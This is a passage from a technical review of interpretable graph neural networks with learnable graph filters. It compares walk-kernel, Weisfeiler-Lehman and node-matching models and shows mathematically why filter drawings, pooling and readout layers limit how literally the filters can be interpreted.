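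The larger test repeats Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis's design of five planted motifs, with 2,000 graphs per dataset and backgrounds of 30 to 50 nodes. The two graphs in each pair share a random background, so the classes differ only in the inserted part and the edges that connect it. Cosmo and colleagues trained eight filters per dataset and drew the one with the strongest response. They found these filters very similar to the motifs, with a few missing or misplaced edges, for example in the ring and the wheel. Responses were also highest around the planted motif.

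These pictures are better than RWNN's. The model had no pruning step to tidy them up, and its kernel responds to more than the total number of walks. But Cosmo and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and did not draw the other seven filters, so it is unclear whether the model had more than one good detector or what the other filters contributed.

Two models trained on MUTAG from different random starting points learned similar leading filters. The leading filters were selected by setting each filter's response to zero and measuring how much the loss rose.

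GKNN is slow to train. An epoch on MUTAG took 10 seconds, against 0.21 seconds for GIN, a standard message-passing model. Cosmo and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, so training one model for MUTAG's 188 molecules would take nearly three hours. GKNN reached 85.7% accuracy on MUTAG, compared with 82.5% for RWNN and 82.4% for KerGNN under the same protocol. On NCI1, where atoms have 37 possible labels, GKNN reached 73.6% and GIN 78.6%. Cosmo and colleagues attribute GKNN's lower accuracy on NCI1 to the difficulty of optimising filters with so many labels.

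### RWK+CN: how little of the filter the walk kernel used

Apart from the mismatched colours, Lee and colleagues found that most of a filter's parameters make no separate difference to the old walk kernel. Its response for walks of length $p$ can be rewritten as

$$k^{(p)}=\sum_{a,b}\left[X^\top A^pX\right]_{ab}\left[Z^\top W^pZ\right]_{ab},$$

where $A$ and $X$ describe the input and $W$ and $Z$ describe the filter, after any ReLU. The sum runs over pairs of features and no longer refers to individual nodes. For one-hot atom types, the entry for carbon and nitrogen is the number of length-$p$ walks from a carbon to a nitrogen. On MUTAG, which has seven atom types, a filter affects the response only through one seven-by-seven table for each walk length, whether it has six nodes or sixty. Without node features the table shrinks to a single number, which is why RWNN's filters for the planted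 motifs could only rescale a few walk counts.

The corrected kernel uses more of the filter, but only if the nodes have different colours. Lee and colleagues therefore add "structural colours", extra node features computed with a small, untrained neural network. On identical unlabelled graphs in which every node has three neighbours, the filter learned with the old kernel had an average edit distance of 4.38 from the true graph. With the corrected kernel, the distance fell to 4.10 using structural colours and 3.89 using a unique identifier for every node. These gains are real but small. Structural colours also make the filter harder to read, because they are the output of a random network and do not correspond to anything a chemist could name.

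### Filters that describe the data

In its full form, with the penalty for similarity between the $k$ filters $H_i$, the objective that Lee and colleagues used for training without class labels is

$$\max_{H_1,\dots,H_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}K(G,H_i)\;-\;\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}K(H_i,H_j).$$

They call the resulting filters descriptive, unlike a classifier's discriminative filters. For MUTAG, a carbon ring would be a good descriptive filter but perhaps a useless discriminative one. The objective is suited to finding what a set of graphs has in common, and does not explain any classifier's predictions.

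The first term of the objective pushes each filter towards a complete graph, because with non-negative features an extra edge can only raise the filter's response. Lee and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the total edge weight, and they remove the weakest edges before drawing a filter. The edges shown depend on the strength of the penalty and the cutoff as well as on the data.

Lee and colleagues also found a problem with RWNN's ReLU. It sets any edge with a negative initial weight to zero and has no gradient there, so training cannot bring the edge back. If the initial weights are uniform between −1 and 1, as in their own runs, about half of a filter's possible edges would be missing from the start. An edge missing from a picture of an RWNN filter may therefore not reflect anything in the data. They use a sigmoid instead, which always has a gradient.

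### A filter as a weight matrix

The corrected kernel has a close relative among ordinary graph network layers. Lee and colleagues compute it without building the product graph, by starting from the table of node similarities $Y_0=XZ^\top$ and repeating the step

$$Y\leftarrow AYW^\top,$$

followed by an entry-by-entry multiplication with $Y_0$. A graph convolutional layer, apart from its normalisation and nonlinear function, computes $\tilde AXW$. The filter's adjacency matrix therefore does the job of an ordinary weight matrix, and each node of the filter does the job of a feature channel. RWK+CN differs from a standard network in the multiplication by $Y_0$ and in its use of the same $W$ at every step.

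This seems to be a better reason for caution about drawings of filters than for drawing the weights of ordinary networks. $W$ looks like a small molecule mainly because $Z$ attaches atom types to its rows, and that link weakens once an earlier layer transforms the input features. Lee and colleagues likewise regard only a single layer of such filters as giving meaningful similarity scores, and call the output of several layers uninterpretable.

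The trainable version of the kernel replaces the filter's adjacency matrix with a fully connected layer, so the filter can no longer be drawn as a graph. On ZINC, a dataset of drug-like molecules, its average error in predicting a solubility-related property was 0.208, compared with 0.326 for graph convolutional layers.

The corrected kernel also helped existing models that use filters. When KerGNN predicted how often a substructure occurs, the kernel reduced the error for triangles from 0.117 to 0.080 but did not help with stars. The triangle result used a learned normalisation that keeps long walks from dominating the score. In ten tests on detecting rare active compounds, recall rose by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. These results suggest that the kernel measures local structure somewhat better, but they do not show that its filters depict that structure.

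### GOMKCN: one partner for each node

GOMKCN gives every node a description of its surroundings and then looks for the best one-to-one pairing between the nodes of a neighbourhood and the nodes of a filter. The description, called a subtree encoding, starts with the node's own features $f_v^0$ and adds up the neighbours' vectors level by level, weighted by the edges:

$$f_v^i=\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}a_{uv}\,f_u^{i-1}.$$

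For carbon atoms without other features, $f_v^1$ is the number of neighbours and $f_v^2$ is the number of two-step walks from $v$. Two nodes are similar if their encodings agree at every level,

$$s(u,v)=\sum_{i=0}^{t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f_u^i-f_v^i\rVert^2}{d\tau}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\tau$ sets how strict the comparison is. The response is the sum of $s$ over the matched pairs under the pairing that makes this sum largest. Similarities between unmatched nodes do not count.

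In the example of the path and the triangle, with $d\tau=1$, all three pairs agree at level 0. At level 1, the middle node of the path has two neighbours, like the triangle's nodes, so its pair contributes 1. Each end node has only one neighbour, so its pair contributes $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. The total is about 4.7, while a filter that matches the path exactly scores 6, the maximum. In general, the maximum for $n$ nodes is $n(t+1)$, so extra edges can't increase the response indefinitely as they can with walk kernels.

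Finding the best pairing exactly is hard to run in parallel, so Wang and colleagues use a greedy procedure that goes through the nodes of the neighbourhood in order and gives each the most similar filter node still available. They accept that the result may be suboptimal, but they do not discuss that the response can also depend on how the nodes are numbered. Suppose node $a$ has similarities 0.9 and 0.8 to two filter nodes, and node $b$ has 0.85 and 0.1. Taking $a$ first gives a total of 1.0, and taking $b$ first gives 1.65.

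### When the encodings agree but the graphs differ

Wang and colleagues tested whether a filter could learn a given six-node graph when trained to maximise its response to that graph. In the examples shown, GOMKCN's filters recovered the graph's edges and features. A filter using Lee and colleagues' walk kernel became a complete graph with every feature equal to 1, which Wang and colleagues attribute to walks that revisit nodes. A simpler explanation is that the walk kernel increases with every edge weight and feature, so maximising it pushes them all to 1, the cap set in the experiment. Wang and colleagues do not mention the penalty on edge weights that Lee and colleagues used to prevent this outcome.

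They conclude from the test that their encoding is unique for unweighted graphs with features between 0 and 1. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles, which 1-WL cannot distinguish, are a counterexample within their setting of six-node graphs with identical features. The two graphs have the same encodings, and each gets the maximum score against the other.

A second problem is that their pictures omit any edge with a weight of 0.5 or less. For example, a filter of six identical nodes in which all 15 possible edges have weight 0.4 gives a hexagon the maximum response, because each node's weighted number of neighbours is $5\times0.4=2$, the same as in a hexagon. But the filter's picture would be six unconnected dots. Both examples follow from the published formulas, but training may not produce such filters. Distinctive node features would rule them out.

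### Four filters for four motifs

For their main test of interpretability, Wang and colleagues generated 8,000 graphs, each a Barabási–Albert graph of 25 nodes with one of four motifs attached: Book, Diamond, Circle or Email. The motif determined the class. They trained GOMKCN with four filters of six nodes each and took each filter's highest response over the whole graph. The model classified every test graph correctly, the four filters closely resembled the four motifs, and the responses showed where the motif was.

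The model is given the right number of filters, four for four motifs, but nobody who trains a classifier on real molecules knows in advance how many structures matter. Taking the highest response also favours one filter per motif, since a single good match is enough to identify the class. Unlike the pairs that Cosmo and colleagues generated, the classes have no controls with equal numbers of edges, so perfect accuracy alone would not prove that the model recognises shapes. The match between filters and motifs is therefore more informative than the accuracy.

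In another experiment, Wang and colleagues attached ten copies each of four motifs (a house, a cup, a wheel and a crown) to a random graph, for 1,000 nodes in all. They then trained eight filters without class labels to represent the most frequent neighbourhoods. Four filters matched the planted motifs, three looked like patterns from the random graph, and the last resembled part of a motif. This is a good result for pattern mining, but someone who did not know the motifs would have had to choose among eight plausible patterns. The filters were also the right size, since the 40 motifs contain 240 nodes, or six each on average.

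On standard datasets, GOMKCN reached 67.0% accuracy on ENZYMES, against 53.0% for KerGNN, and 88.5% on REDDIT-BINARY, against 76.2%. These gains are much larger than those from Lee and colleagues' correction, so better matching can improve accuracy, at least on some data.

### How literally the drawings can be read

| | GKNN | RWK+CN | GOMKCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Edges present or absent, one label per node | Weighted edges, real-valued features | Weighted edges, real-valued features |
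| Gradients | Estimated from graphs one edit apart | Exact | Exact for a given pairing, none for the choice of pairing |
| Cost | About 48 times GIN's training time on MUTAG | Slightly more than KerGNN | Grows with the square of the filter size |
| Drawing | The graph that the kernel uses | Weakest edges removed | Edges above 0.5 only |

GKNN produces the most literal drawings of its filters because it doesn't train them with ordinary gradients. The other two methods train faster but need a cutoff to decide which weights to draw as edges. Even an exact drawing of a GKNN filter doesn't show which other graphs would have worked equally well.

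*Are Graph Attention Networks Able to Model Structural Information?* (2025) feeds the responses of GKNN-style filters into a graph attention network as extra node features, with a loss term that pushes the filters apart. Because the filters supply only some of the network's inputs, drawing them shows only part of the model. Proszewska and Siddharth observe that researchers had mostly judged filters by looking at them. They evaluated existing filter models quantitatively and used the results to design a new one, XGKN, which they report keeps high accuracy and gives better explanations.

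Other models compare whole graphs by optimal transport, the most efficient way of moving one distribution onto another. *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis* (2025) describes an early example from 2022 that replaces the usual pooling with a list of distances between the input and learnable template graphs. *A dictionary learning framework for graphs via filters and optimal transport* (2026) trains a small set of graphs, called atoms, so that weighted combinations of them reproduce each training graph. Its experiment used 50 graphs of 32 nodes with two kinds of community structure, and tested whether the weights alone could tell the two kinds apart. Like RWK+CN's unsupervised filters, the atoms are trained to reproduce the data, whether or not the parts they reproduce separate the classes.

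## What a picture of a filter does and does not determine

GKNN's drawings show exactly the graph that its kernel uses, but a different graph might have served the classifier just as well. Two filters that look different are equivalent if they give the same response to every input. A classifier makes the same predictions with either one, so the data and the training loss give no reason to prefer one drawing over the other. Walk kernels have a great many equivalent filters, which can be found using the rewritten kernel formula of Lee and colleagues. That formula is published, but the examples in this section, which are derived from it and from the other models' formulas, are not.

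### What the walk kernel keeps of a filter

The formula follows from a property of the product graph. Take a filter with edge weights $W$ (after the ReLU) and node features $Z$, and an input with adjacency matrix $A$ and features $X$. Then $A_\times^p$ is the Kronecker product of $A^p$ and $W^p$, as Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis prove in order to avoid building the product graph. Putting this into $k^{(p)}=s^\top A_\times^p s$ gives

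$$k^{(p)}=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[XZ^\top W^pZX^\top A^p\right]=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\left(Z^\top W^pZ\right)\left(X^\top A^pX\right)\right].$$

The second form follows from the first because moving $X$ from the front of the product to the back leaves the trace unchanged. Only the first bracket, $M_p=Z^\top W^pZ$, involves the filter, and we call it the filter's walk table. Two filters with the same tables $M_0,\dots,M_P$ respond identically to every input, even if their drawings look different.

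For a filter shaped like a nitro group, O–N–O, with the features in the order N, O, the tables are

$$M_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

They record one nitrogen and two oxygens, two steps from nitrogen to oxygen and two back, and then the two-step walks.

Conversely, if input features can be any real numbers, filters with different tables respond differently to some triangle. If all three nodes of a triangle have the feature vector $x$, the response is $3\cdot2^p\,x^\top M_p\,x$, and the values of $x^\top M_p\,x$ for all $x$ determine the symmetric matrix $M_p$.

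Without node features, $M_p$ is just the filter's weighted count of walks, $\mathbf 1^\top W^p\mathbf 1$.

### A hexagon and two triangles

A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have $6\cdot2^p$ walks of length $p$, for every $p$. The table compares these counts with the counts for the neighbourhoods that KerGNN would extract if the same two graphs were inputs.

| Walks of length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
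|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon as a filter | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Two triangles as a filter | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Neighbourhood of a node in a hexagon (a path) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Neighbourhood of a node in a triangle | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

For walks of length 2, a hexagon filter and a two-triangle filter both give $24\times6=144$ at a node in a hexagon and $24\times12=288$ at a node in a triangle. KerGNN can therefore tell the two graphs apart as inputs, which is the advantage over message passing that Feng and colleagues claim. But it does so equally well with either filter, so a reader learns nothing from seeing triangles in a picture of the filter.

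*Geometric Random Walk Graph Neural Networks via Implicit Layers* extends RWNN to common walks of infinite length and describes the result as equally transparent, but longer walks still don't distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles, which have equal counts at every length.

The readout makes even more filters interchangeable. A single edge of weight 2 has 2, 4, 8 and 16 walks, exactly a third of the hexagon's counts. If the final network multiplies this filter's responses by three, it gets the same numbers as it would from the hexagon, so the classifier can use this edge in place of a six-membered ring.

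Feng and colleagues' proof of KerGNN's expressive power supports the same conclusion. It needs a filter that responds differently to any two inputs with different walk features, and it constructs one by setting the filter's feature vector to $1, 2c, (2c)^2$ and so on, where $c$ is the largest entry in the inputs' feature vectors. For graphs without node features, a single node with a self-loop of weight $2c$ has exactly these walk counts, so the filter that best distinguishes inputs in the proof can be drawn as a dot with a loop. Feng and colleagues also suggest a one-node filter for separating the hexagon from the triangles, which works only if the node has a self-loop, because otherwise it has no walks beyond length 0.

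### A chain of atoms and a single edge

Atom labels do not remove the problem. Take a chain of three carbons, C–C–C, and compare it with a filter that has only two nodes. One node has the carbon feature at strength $\sqrt2$, the other has it at strength 1, and the edge between them has weight $\sqrt2$. The chain's table entries for carbon are 3, 4, 6 and 8. For the two-node filter, they are

$$2+1=3,\qquad 2\cdot\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2\cdot1=4,\qquad 2\cdot3=6,\qquad 2\cdot4=8.$$

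The last two follow because squaring the edge matrix multiplies by 2. The two filters agree at every length, so they are equivalent. Both meet RWNN's requirements, since neither has a negative edge or a self-loop.

The equivalence comes from a rotation. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning $Q^\top Q=I$, then replacing $W$ by $QWQ^\top$ and $Z$ by $QZ$ leaves every walk table unchanged:

$$(QZ)^\top\left(QWQ^\top\right)^p(QZ)=Z^\top W^pZ.$$

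For the chain, $Q$ replaces the two end carbons with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The sum becomes the node of strength $\sqrt2$. The difference has no features and no edges, so we can delete it.

The same rotation turns any star with $k$ identical leaves into a single edge of weight $\sqrt k$, whose outer node has the leaves' feature multiplied by $\sqrt k$. The nitro group O–N–O, for example, becomes one edge of weight $\sqrt 2$ between nitrogen and an oxygen whose feature is multiplied by $\sqrt 2$. Where the leaves of KerGNN's star-shaped REDDIT-BINARY filters have the same features, replacing the star with a single edge would not change the classifier's behaviour.

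Rotations can also mix the node labels without changing the edges. Consider a triangle with one carbon, one nitrogen and one oxygen, all edges having weight 1. Suppose we change each node's features to $-\tfrac13$ of its own element and $\tfrac23$ of each of the other two. The new triangle gives the same response to every input, but a picture that coloured each node by its strongest feature would look quite different.

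A typical six-node filter with positive edge weights and linearly independent node features belongs to a ten-parameter family of equivalent filters. A rotation of a six-node filter has 15 free angles. RWNN forbids self-loops, so all six diagonal entries of $QWQ^\top$ must remain zero. Rotations preserve the sum of the diagonal, so this imposes only five independent conditions and leaves ten free angles. Small rotations also keep positive edge weights positive. For ten nodes, the larger of the two sizes that Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis tried on real datasets, the family has 36 parameters, compared with 45 edge weights.

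KerGNN's written definition is even looser because it doesn't rule out self-loops or negative weights. Any symmetric $W$ becomes diagonal under some rotation, so every undirected filter under that definition has an equivalent with no edges between different nodes and at most one loop on each node.

With shorter walks, even more filters are equivalent. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis were surprised that RWNN limited to one step beat the versions with two and three steps on five of their ten datasets, and suggested that longer walks might carry no useful information there. With one step, only $M_0$ and $M_1$ matter, so all-carbon filters with the same number of atoms and the same number of bonds are equivalent. For example, a six-membered ring could be exchanged for a triangle with a tail of three atoms.

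### A prism and a bipartite graph

GKNN filters have whole edges and single labels, which excludes rotations because a rotated filter generally has fractional weights. GKNN also requires each filter to be connected, which rules out the pair of triangles but not the triangular prism or the graph $K_{3,3}$. The prism is two triangles with an edge between each pair of corresponding corners. $K_{3,3}$ has two groups of three nodes, with an edge from every node of one group to every node of the other. Both graphs have six nodes and nine edges, and every node has three neighbours.

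If all the nodes of the prism and $K_{3,3}$ have the same label, the Weisfeiler-Lehman colouring gives all twelve the same colour in each round, so under GKNN's usual kernel the two graphs give the same response to every input. The prism contains two triangles and $K_{3,3}$ contains none. Both are within the limits of six and eight nodes that Cosmo and colleagues used on real datasets.

Cosmo and colleagues prove that GKNN can identify graphs containing triangles, which is again a result about inputs. For the prism and $K_{3,3}$, even that depends on the radius of the neighbourhoods. With radius 1, a node's neighbourhood includes a triangle in the prism but is a star in $K_{3,3}$, and the kernel can distinguish them. With radius 2 or more, every neighbourhood is the whole graph, so GKNN cannot separate the two graphs as inputs either. Cosmo and colleagues used radius 3 in the baseline for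 their MUTAG experiments.

### What the literature proves about walks

Theoretical work on these kernels has mostly studied which inputs they can distinguish, but the results also apply to filters because the kernel is symmetric in its two graphs. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Walking* (Kriege, 2022) defines two nodes as walk indistinguishable if the walks starting from them have the same label sequences with the same counts. Two nodes with the same 1-WL colour after $\ell$ rounds are walk indistinguishable up to length $\ell$. The converse holds for lengths 0 and 1 but fails from length 2 onwards. In Kriege's counterexample, an unlabelled graph of ten nodes, two nodes have equal numbers of walks at every length, but 1-WL separates them after two rounds.

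Graphs with the same 1-WL colours are therefore also equivalent as filters for a walk kernel. For example, the prism and $K_{3,3}$ each have $6\cdot3^p$ walks of length $p$. Some graphs that 1-WL distinguishes are also equivalent for walk kernels.

Kriege also shows how to make walks as discriminating as 1-WL. The modified kernel groups walks by their starting node and, after each step, replaces the walk count for each pair of nodes with a similarity score that can be made as strict as an exact match. On standard datasets, kernels of this kind matched or exceeded the accuracy of Weisfeiler-Leman kernels. Kriege cautions that walk labels are not necessarily worse for learning just because they are less able to tell nodes apart. This is reassuring for prediction, but it also means that accuracy cannot be used to detect when a filter's shape is undetermined.

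### RWNN's planted motifs reconsidered

In the planted-motif test of Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis, RWNN had only the counts of walks up to length $P=3$ to go on. For an input with node degrees $d_v$, these amount to four numbers:

$$n,\qquad \sum_v d_v,\qquad \sum_v d_v^2,\qquad 2\sum_{\{u,v\}\in E}d_ud_v.$$

They are the number of nodes, the sum of the degrees, the sum of the squared degrees, and twice the sum over edges of the product of the degrees at the two ends. Because the hexagon and the two triangles have the same values for all four, no combination of them can count triangles.

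The paper is unclear about whether the model uses all four numbers. It defines the lengths as running from 0 to $P$, but its response matrix has only $P$ columns, starting at length 0, so the lengths would stop at 2 and the fourth number would drop out. Adding node degrees as a feature would not let the model detect triangles either. If $d$ is the vector of degrees, then $d^\top A^pd=\mathbf 1^\top A^{p+2}\mathbf 1$, so the model would only count walks two steps longer.

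The four numbers also carry little information about the class. Each motif and its random counterpart have the same numbers of nodes and edges, so the node count and the degree sum have the same distribution in both classes. If the caveman motif is four separate triangles, each of its twelve nodes has degree two within it, and the squared degrees sum to 48. For a random graph with twelve nodes and twelve edges, the average is about 65. This difference of 17 is small compared with the variation in the background, whose squared degrees sum to about 35,000 for 150 nodes. That sum typically varies by about 230 even among backgrounds with the same numbers of nodes and edges. The fourth number adds a slightly stronger signal, but by a rough estimate the best classifier using all four would be only a few percentage points more accurate than chance on the caveman dataset. The star motif has a hub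 that stands out more, so its classes should be easier to separate.

Why, then, did the caveman filters have triangles? Training cannot have put them there for being triangles. The gradient shows how a change in the weight of the edge between filter nodes $i$ and $j$ affects the walk counts. With $r=W\mathbf 1$ for the total edge weight at each node, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial(\mathbf 1^\top W\mathbf 1)}{\partial W_{ij}}=2,\qquad \frac{\partial(\mathbf 1^\top W^2\mathbf 1)}{\partial W_{ij}}=2(r_i+r_j),$$

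$$\frac{\partial(\mathbf 1^\top W^3\mathbf 1)}{\partial W_{ij}}=2\left[(Wr)_i+(Wr)_j+r_ir_j\right].$$

The training update to each edge of a filter depends only on the walks that start at the edge's two ends. An edge that would close a triangle therefore gets the same update as any other edge whose ends have the same walk counts. Training can make a filter denser or sparser, or concentrate its weight on a few nodes, which could explain the uneven degrees in the star filters. The finer arrangement of the filter's edges comes from the random starting weights.

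Those starting weights alone would produce about as many triangles as the caveman filters have. If each initial weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the ReLU keeps each of the 15 possible edges with probability one half. Six nodes have 20 possible triangles, each present with probability one eighth, so an untrained filter has 2.5 triangles on average. The two caveman filters that Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis show have two each. The same calculation gives an average of 2.8 four-node cycles, the feature they point out in the grid and ladder filters. Their paper does not give the distribution of the starting weights, so the comparison is only indicative.

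### How far richer models narrow the choice

This test was an extreme case because it had no node features. Features make the walk tables larger and rule out many alternatives. If every node of a filter had a different label, $M_1$ would be the filter's adjacency matrix, and anyone who knew the labels could draw the filter from it. Molecules are far from that case, since most of their atoms are carbon. Learned features can also mix, and then rotations remain possible. In the edit-distance tests of Lee and colleagues, giving every node a unique identifier did not help RWNN's kernel. The average distance was 4.41 with identifiers and 4.38 without.

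RWNN's non-negative weights prevent a picture from hiding an edge that lowers the response, but they still permit the two-node filter that replaces C–C–C. A designer could exclude that filter by requiring every node's feature vector to have length 1, because one of its nodes has a feature vector of length $\sqrt2$. This would not exclude the triangle with blurred labels, whose feature vectors already have length 1. Requiring exactly one element per node would exclude the triangle, but would still allow both the all-carbon hexagon and the pair of triangles.

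With the pair weights of KerGNN's "deep" kernel, a rotation that mixes the filter's nodes generally changes the response. But the same number of walks start at each node of the hexagon as at each node of the two triangles, so with the same pair weights the deep kernel also responds identically to both. The carbon chain still has a two-node equivalent if the pair weights for its two end carbons are replaced by their average.

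Kernels that compare more of the graph are better at distinguishing the chain from the two-node filter. For an all-carbon input, the corrected kernel of Lee and colleagues multiplies the input's number of two-step walks by 6 for the chain and by 8 for the two-node filter, so the two are no longer equivalent. In GOMKCN, a two-node filter can match only two of the input's three nodes. The table gives the results for the three pairs, whose nodes are all carbon.

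| Kernel | Hexagon and two triangles | C–C–C and the weighted edge | Prism and $K_{3,3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk kernel (RWNN, KerGNN) | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Corrected walk kernel (RWK+CN) | Equivalent | Different | Equivalent |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel (GKNN) | Equal colour counts, but GKNN's filters must be connected | GKNN has no weighted edges | Equivalent |
| Node matching (GOMKCN) | Equivalent | Different | Equivalent |

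None of the four kernels can distinguish the prism from $K_{3,3}$, because each uses only the kind of information about nodes that 1-WL collects. GKNN can use other kernels, and Cosmo and colleagues tried five on MUTAG, including one that counts small subgraphs and could separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$ by counting triangles. Filters with the same number of each small subgraph would still be equivalent under that kernel, but a triangle in a filter would at least affect the response. The choice of kernel clearly affected accuracy in that experiment, yet Cosmo and colleagues used the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel for all their comparisons with other models.

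## How filter responses are turned into a class

Equivalent filters weaken the link between a filter's drawing and its response. Even if every filter had only one possible drawing, the link between the response and the predicted class would still need checking, because a drawing covers only the comparison between the input and the filter. In their 2026 paper on measuring explanations, Proszewska and Siddharth describe models of this kind as three functions in a row. The first compares the input with the filters, the second pools the responses over the graph, and the third predicts a class from the pooled numbers.

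### Pooling

KerGNN and GKNN produce one response per filter at every node. An average MUTAG molecule has about 18 atoms, so a model with 16 filters produces about 288 responses, and pooling reduces them to 16. GKNN adds up each filter's responses over the nodes, KerGNN adds or averages them, and GOMKCN keeps the highest.

Summing a filter's responses over atoms does not distinguish one strong match from many weak ones. A response of 12 at one atom gives the same total as a response of 1 at each of twelve atoms, so a large molecule can score highly on a ring-shaped filter without matching it closely anywhere. With an average, the same nitro group counts for less in a larger molecule. The maximum does not depend on how many atoms match, so a second nitro group in similar surroundings does not change it.

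RWNN (Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis) compares each filter with the whole graph, so it has nothing to pool. It passes a separate number for each filter and walk length to the final network, which can then treat a filter's length-1 response as evidence for a class and its length-2 response as evidence against it.

### Networks that reverse a response

RWNN, KerGNN and GKNN all pass these numbers to a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron. A network with two hidden units can already turn a strong response into evidence against a class. Let $z$ be the pooled response of a ring-shaped filter, and let the score for "mutagenic" be

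$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-6).$$

The score is 0 at $z=2$, rises to 4 at $z=6$ and falls to −2 at $z=12$, so a moderate match supports the class and a very strong match counts against it. A classifier with the ring-shaped MUTAG filters of Feng and colleagues could therefore count a strong ring response as evidence that a compound is non-mutagenic.

Some tasks need such reversals. In BAMultiShapes, graphs with exactly two of the three motifs (house, grid and wheel) belong to class 1. Adding a house therefore moves a graph with a grid from class 0 to class 1, but moves a graph with a grid and a wheel from class 1 to class 0. A correct classifier has to count the house as evidence for class 1 in the first graph and against it in the second, and no picture of a house filter can show that. A linear readout of three perfect motif detectors could still do quite well, because with equal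 weights and a suitable threshold it would misclassify only the graphs that contain all three motifs.

Pictures of filter responses also leave out the final layers. Wang and colleagues colour each node by how well its neighbourhood matches a filter and present the result as an interpretation of the prediction. Without the final layers, the picture doesn't show whether a filter raises or lowers the score of the predicted class, so a bright node may match a filter that lowers it. This was unlikely to mislead anyone in their test with four filters for four motifs, but it could easily do so on molecules.

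### What reaches the readout without a filter

KerGNN's readout also receives the summed raw node features, which bypass the filters. If each node's feature is its degree, the sum is twice the number of edges, so in BA-2motifs it would be about 50 for graphs with a cycle and 52 for graphs with a house. A KerGNN with degree features could therefore solve the task without its final network using any filter responses. This follows from the published formula and the dataset's averages. Proszewska and Siddharth left node features out when they evaluated KerGNN on the synthetic datasets, which rules out this shortcut in their evaluation.

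Filters in deeper layers are harder to read because their node features represent responses to the filters in the layer below instead of atoms. KerGNN keeps the input's edges in every layer, so an edge in a second-layer filter still corresponds to a bond. But if the first layer has 32 filters, a six-node filter in the second has 192 feature values, and a reader would need to understand all 32 first-layer filters to interpret them.

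In the 2021 version of GKNN, Cosmo and colleagues replace the responses at each node with a single label before the second layer. They group the nodes of the current training batch into clusters with similar responses and label each node with its cluster number. A second-layer filter might then contain two nodes labelled 4 joined to one labelled 9. The training signal does not pass back through the clustering, so Cosmo and colleagues add direct connections from each layer to the readout. First-layer filters learn only through these connections, so training never adjusts those filters to suit the second layer.

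### A linear readout

Proszewska and Siddharth (2024), in *Graph Kernel Convolutions for Interpretable Classification*, argue that perceptrons limit the interpretability of filter models and that a single linear layer can replace them. Their classifier applies batch normalisation and a ReLU to the kernel responses, pools the results into a vector $\hat z$ and computes

$$\text{logits}=\hat z^\top W.$$

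A logit is the score of a class before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. $W$ has a row for each pooled response and a column for each class, so a reader can look up how much a filter adds to or subtracts from each class's logit.

They also assign an equal share of the filters to each class. The weights that connect a filter to its own class start at 1, and the weights that connect it to other classes start at −0.5. A contrastive loss then pushes the filters to specialise:

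$$L_{\mathrm{CTR}}=-\log\frac{\max\exp(Z_y/\tau)}{\sum\exp(Z_{\neg y}/\tau)+\max\exp(Z_y/\tau)}.$$

$Z_y$ contains the normalised responses, at all nodes, of the filters assigned to the correct class $y$, and $Z_{\neg y}$ contains those of all other filters. The parameter $\tau$ sets how much the strongest responses dominate. The loss is low if at least one filter of the correct class responds strongly somewhere in the graph and the other filters respond weakly everywhere. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of this loss.

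The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a filter whose weights in $W$ are 2 for one class and 3 for the other counts against the first class despite its positive weight. On MUTAG, Proszewska and Siddharth used 16 filters and pooled each filter's responses by sum, mean and maximum, which gives 96 weights across the two classes. If a filter has a positive weight on its maximum and a negative weight on its sum, one strong match supports the class but many matches count against it.

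In *GraphNNK*, Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that linear softmax layers themselves limit the interpretability of graph networks. They favour methods that express a prediction as a weighted average of similar training examples. For filter models, the larger difficulty seems to be interpreting the filter responses that the weights multiply. A weight of 1 on a cycle-shaped filter is easy to understand only if a high response means that the graph contains a cycle.

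With a walk kernel, it does not, because the house has every walk in the cycle, plus those that use its extra edge. Without node features, the two motifs have the following responses to each other, summed over walks of length 0 to 3 (these values are calculated from the kernel formula, not published).

| Filter | Response to a five-node cycle | Response to a house |
|---|---|---|
| Five-node cycle | 2,125 | 3,705 |
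| House | 3,705 | 6,545 |

Both filters respond more strongly to the house, and the house filter gives the higher response to both inputs. The cycle filter can give the higher response to a cycle only after batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses by their own average and spread. The classifier therefore uses the difference between two rescaled walk counts, and reading the weights in $W$ as "cycle filter supports cycle class" describes this calculation only loosely.

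### Four classifiers with the same accuracy

Proszewska and Siddharth tested their design on BA-2motifs with four classifiers. Each classifier had two five-node filters and averaged their responses over the graph.

| Kernel | Final layers | Contrastive loss | Filters, as judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphlet kernel, which counts small subgraphs | Linear | Yes | Resemble the cycle and the house |
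| Random walk kernel | Linear | Yes | Resemble the cycle and the house |
| Random walk kernel | Perceptron | Yes | Less like the motifs |
| Random walk kernel | Linear | No | Less like the motifs |

All four classifiers reached between 98% and 100% accuracy, so accuracy did not show which ones had recognisable filters, at least on a task this easy. A perceptron can use any two responses that differ consistently between the classes, so it puts less pressure on each filter to represent one class.

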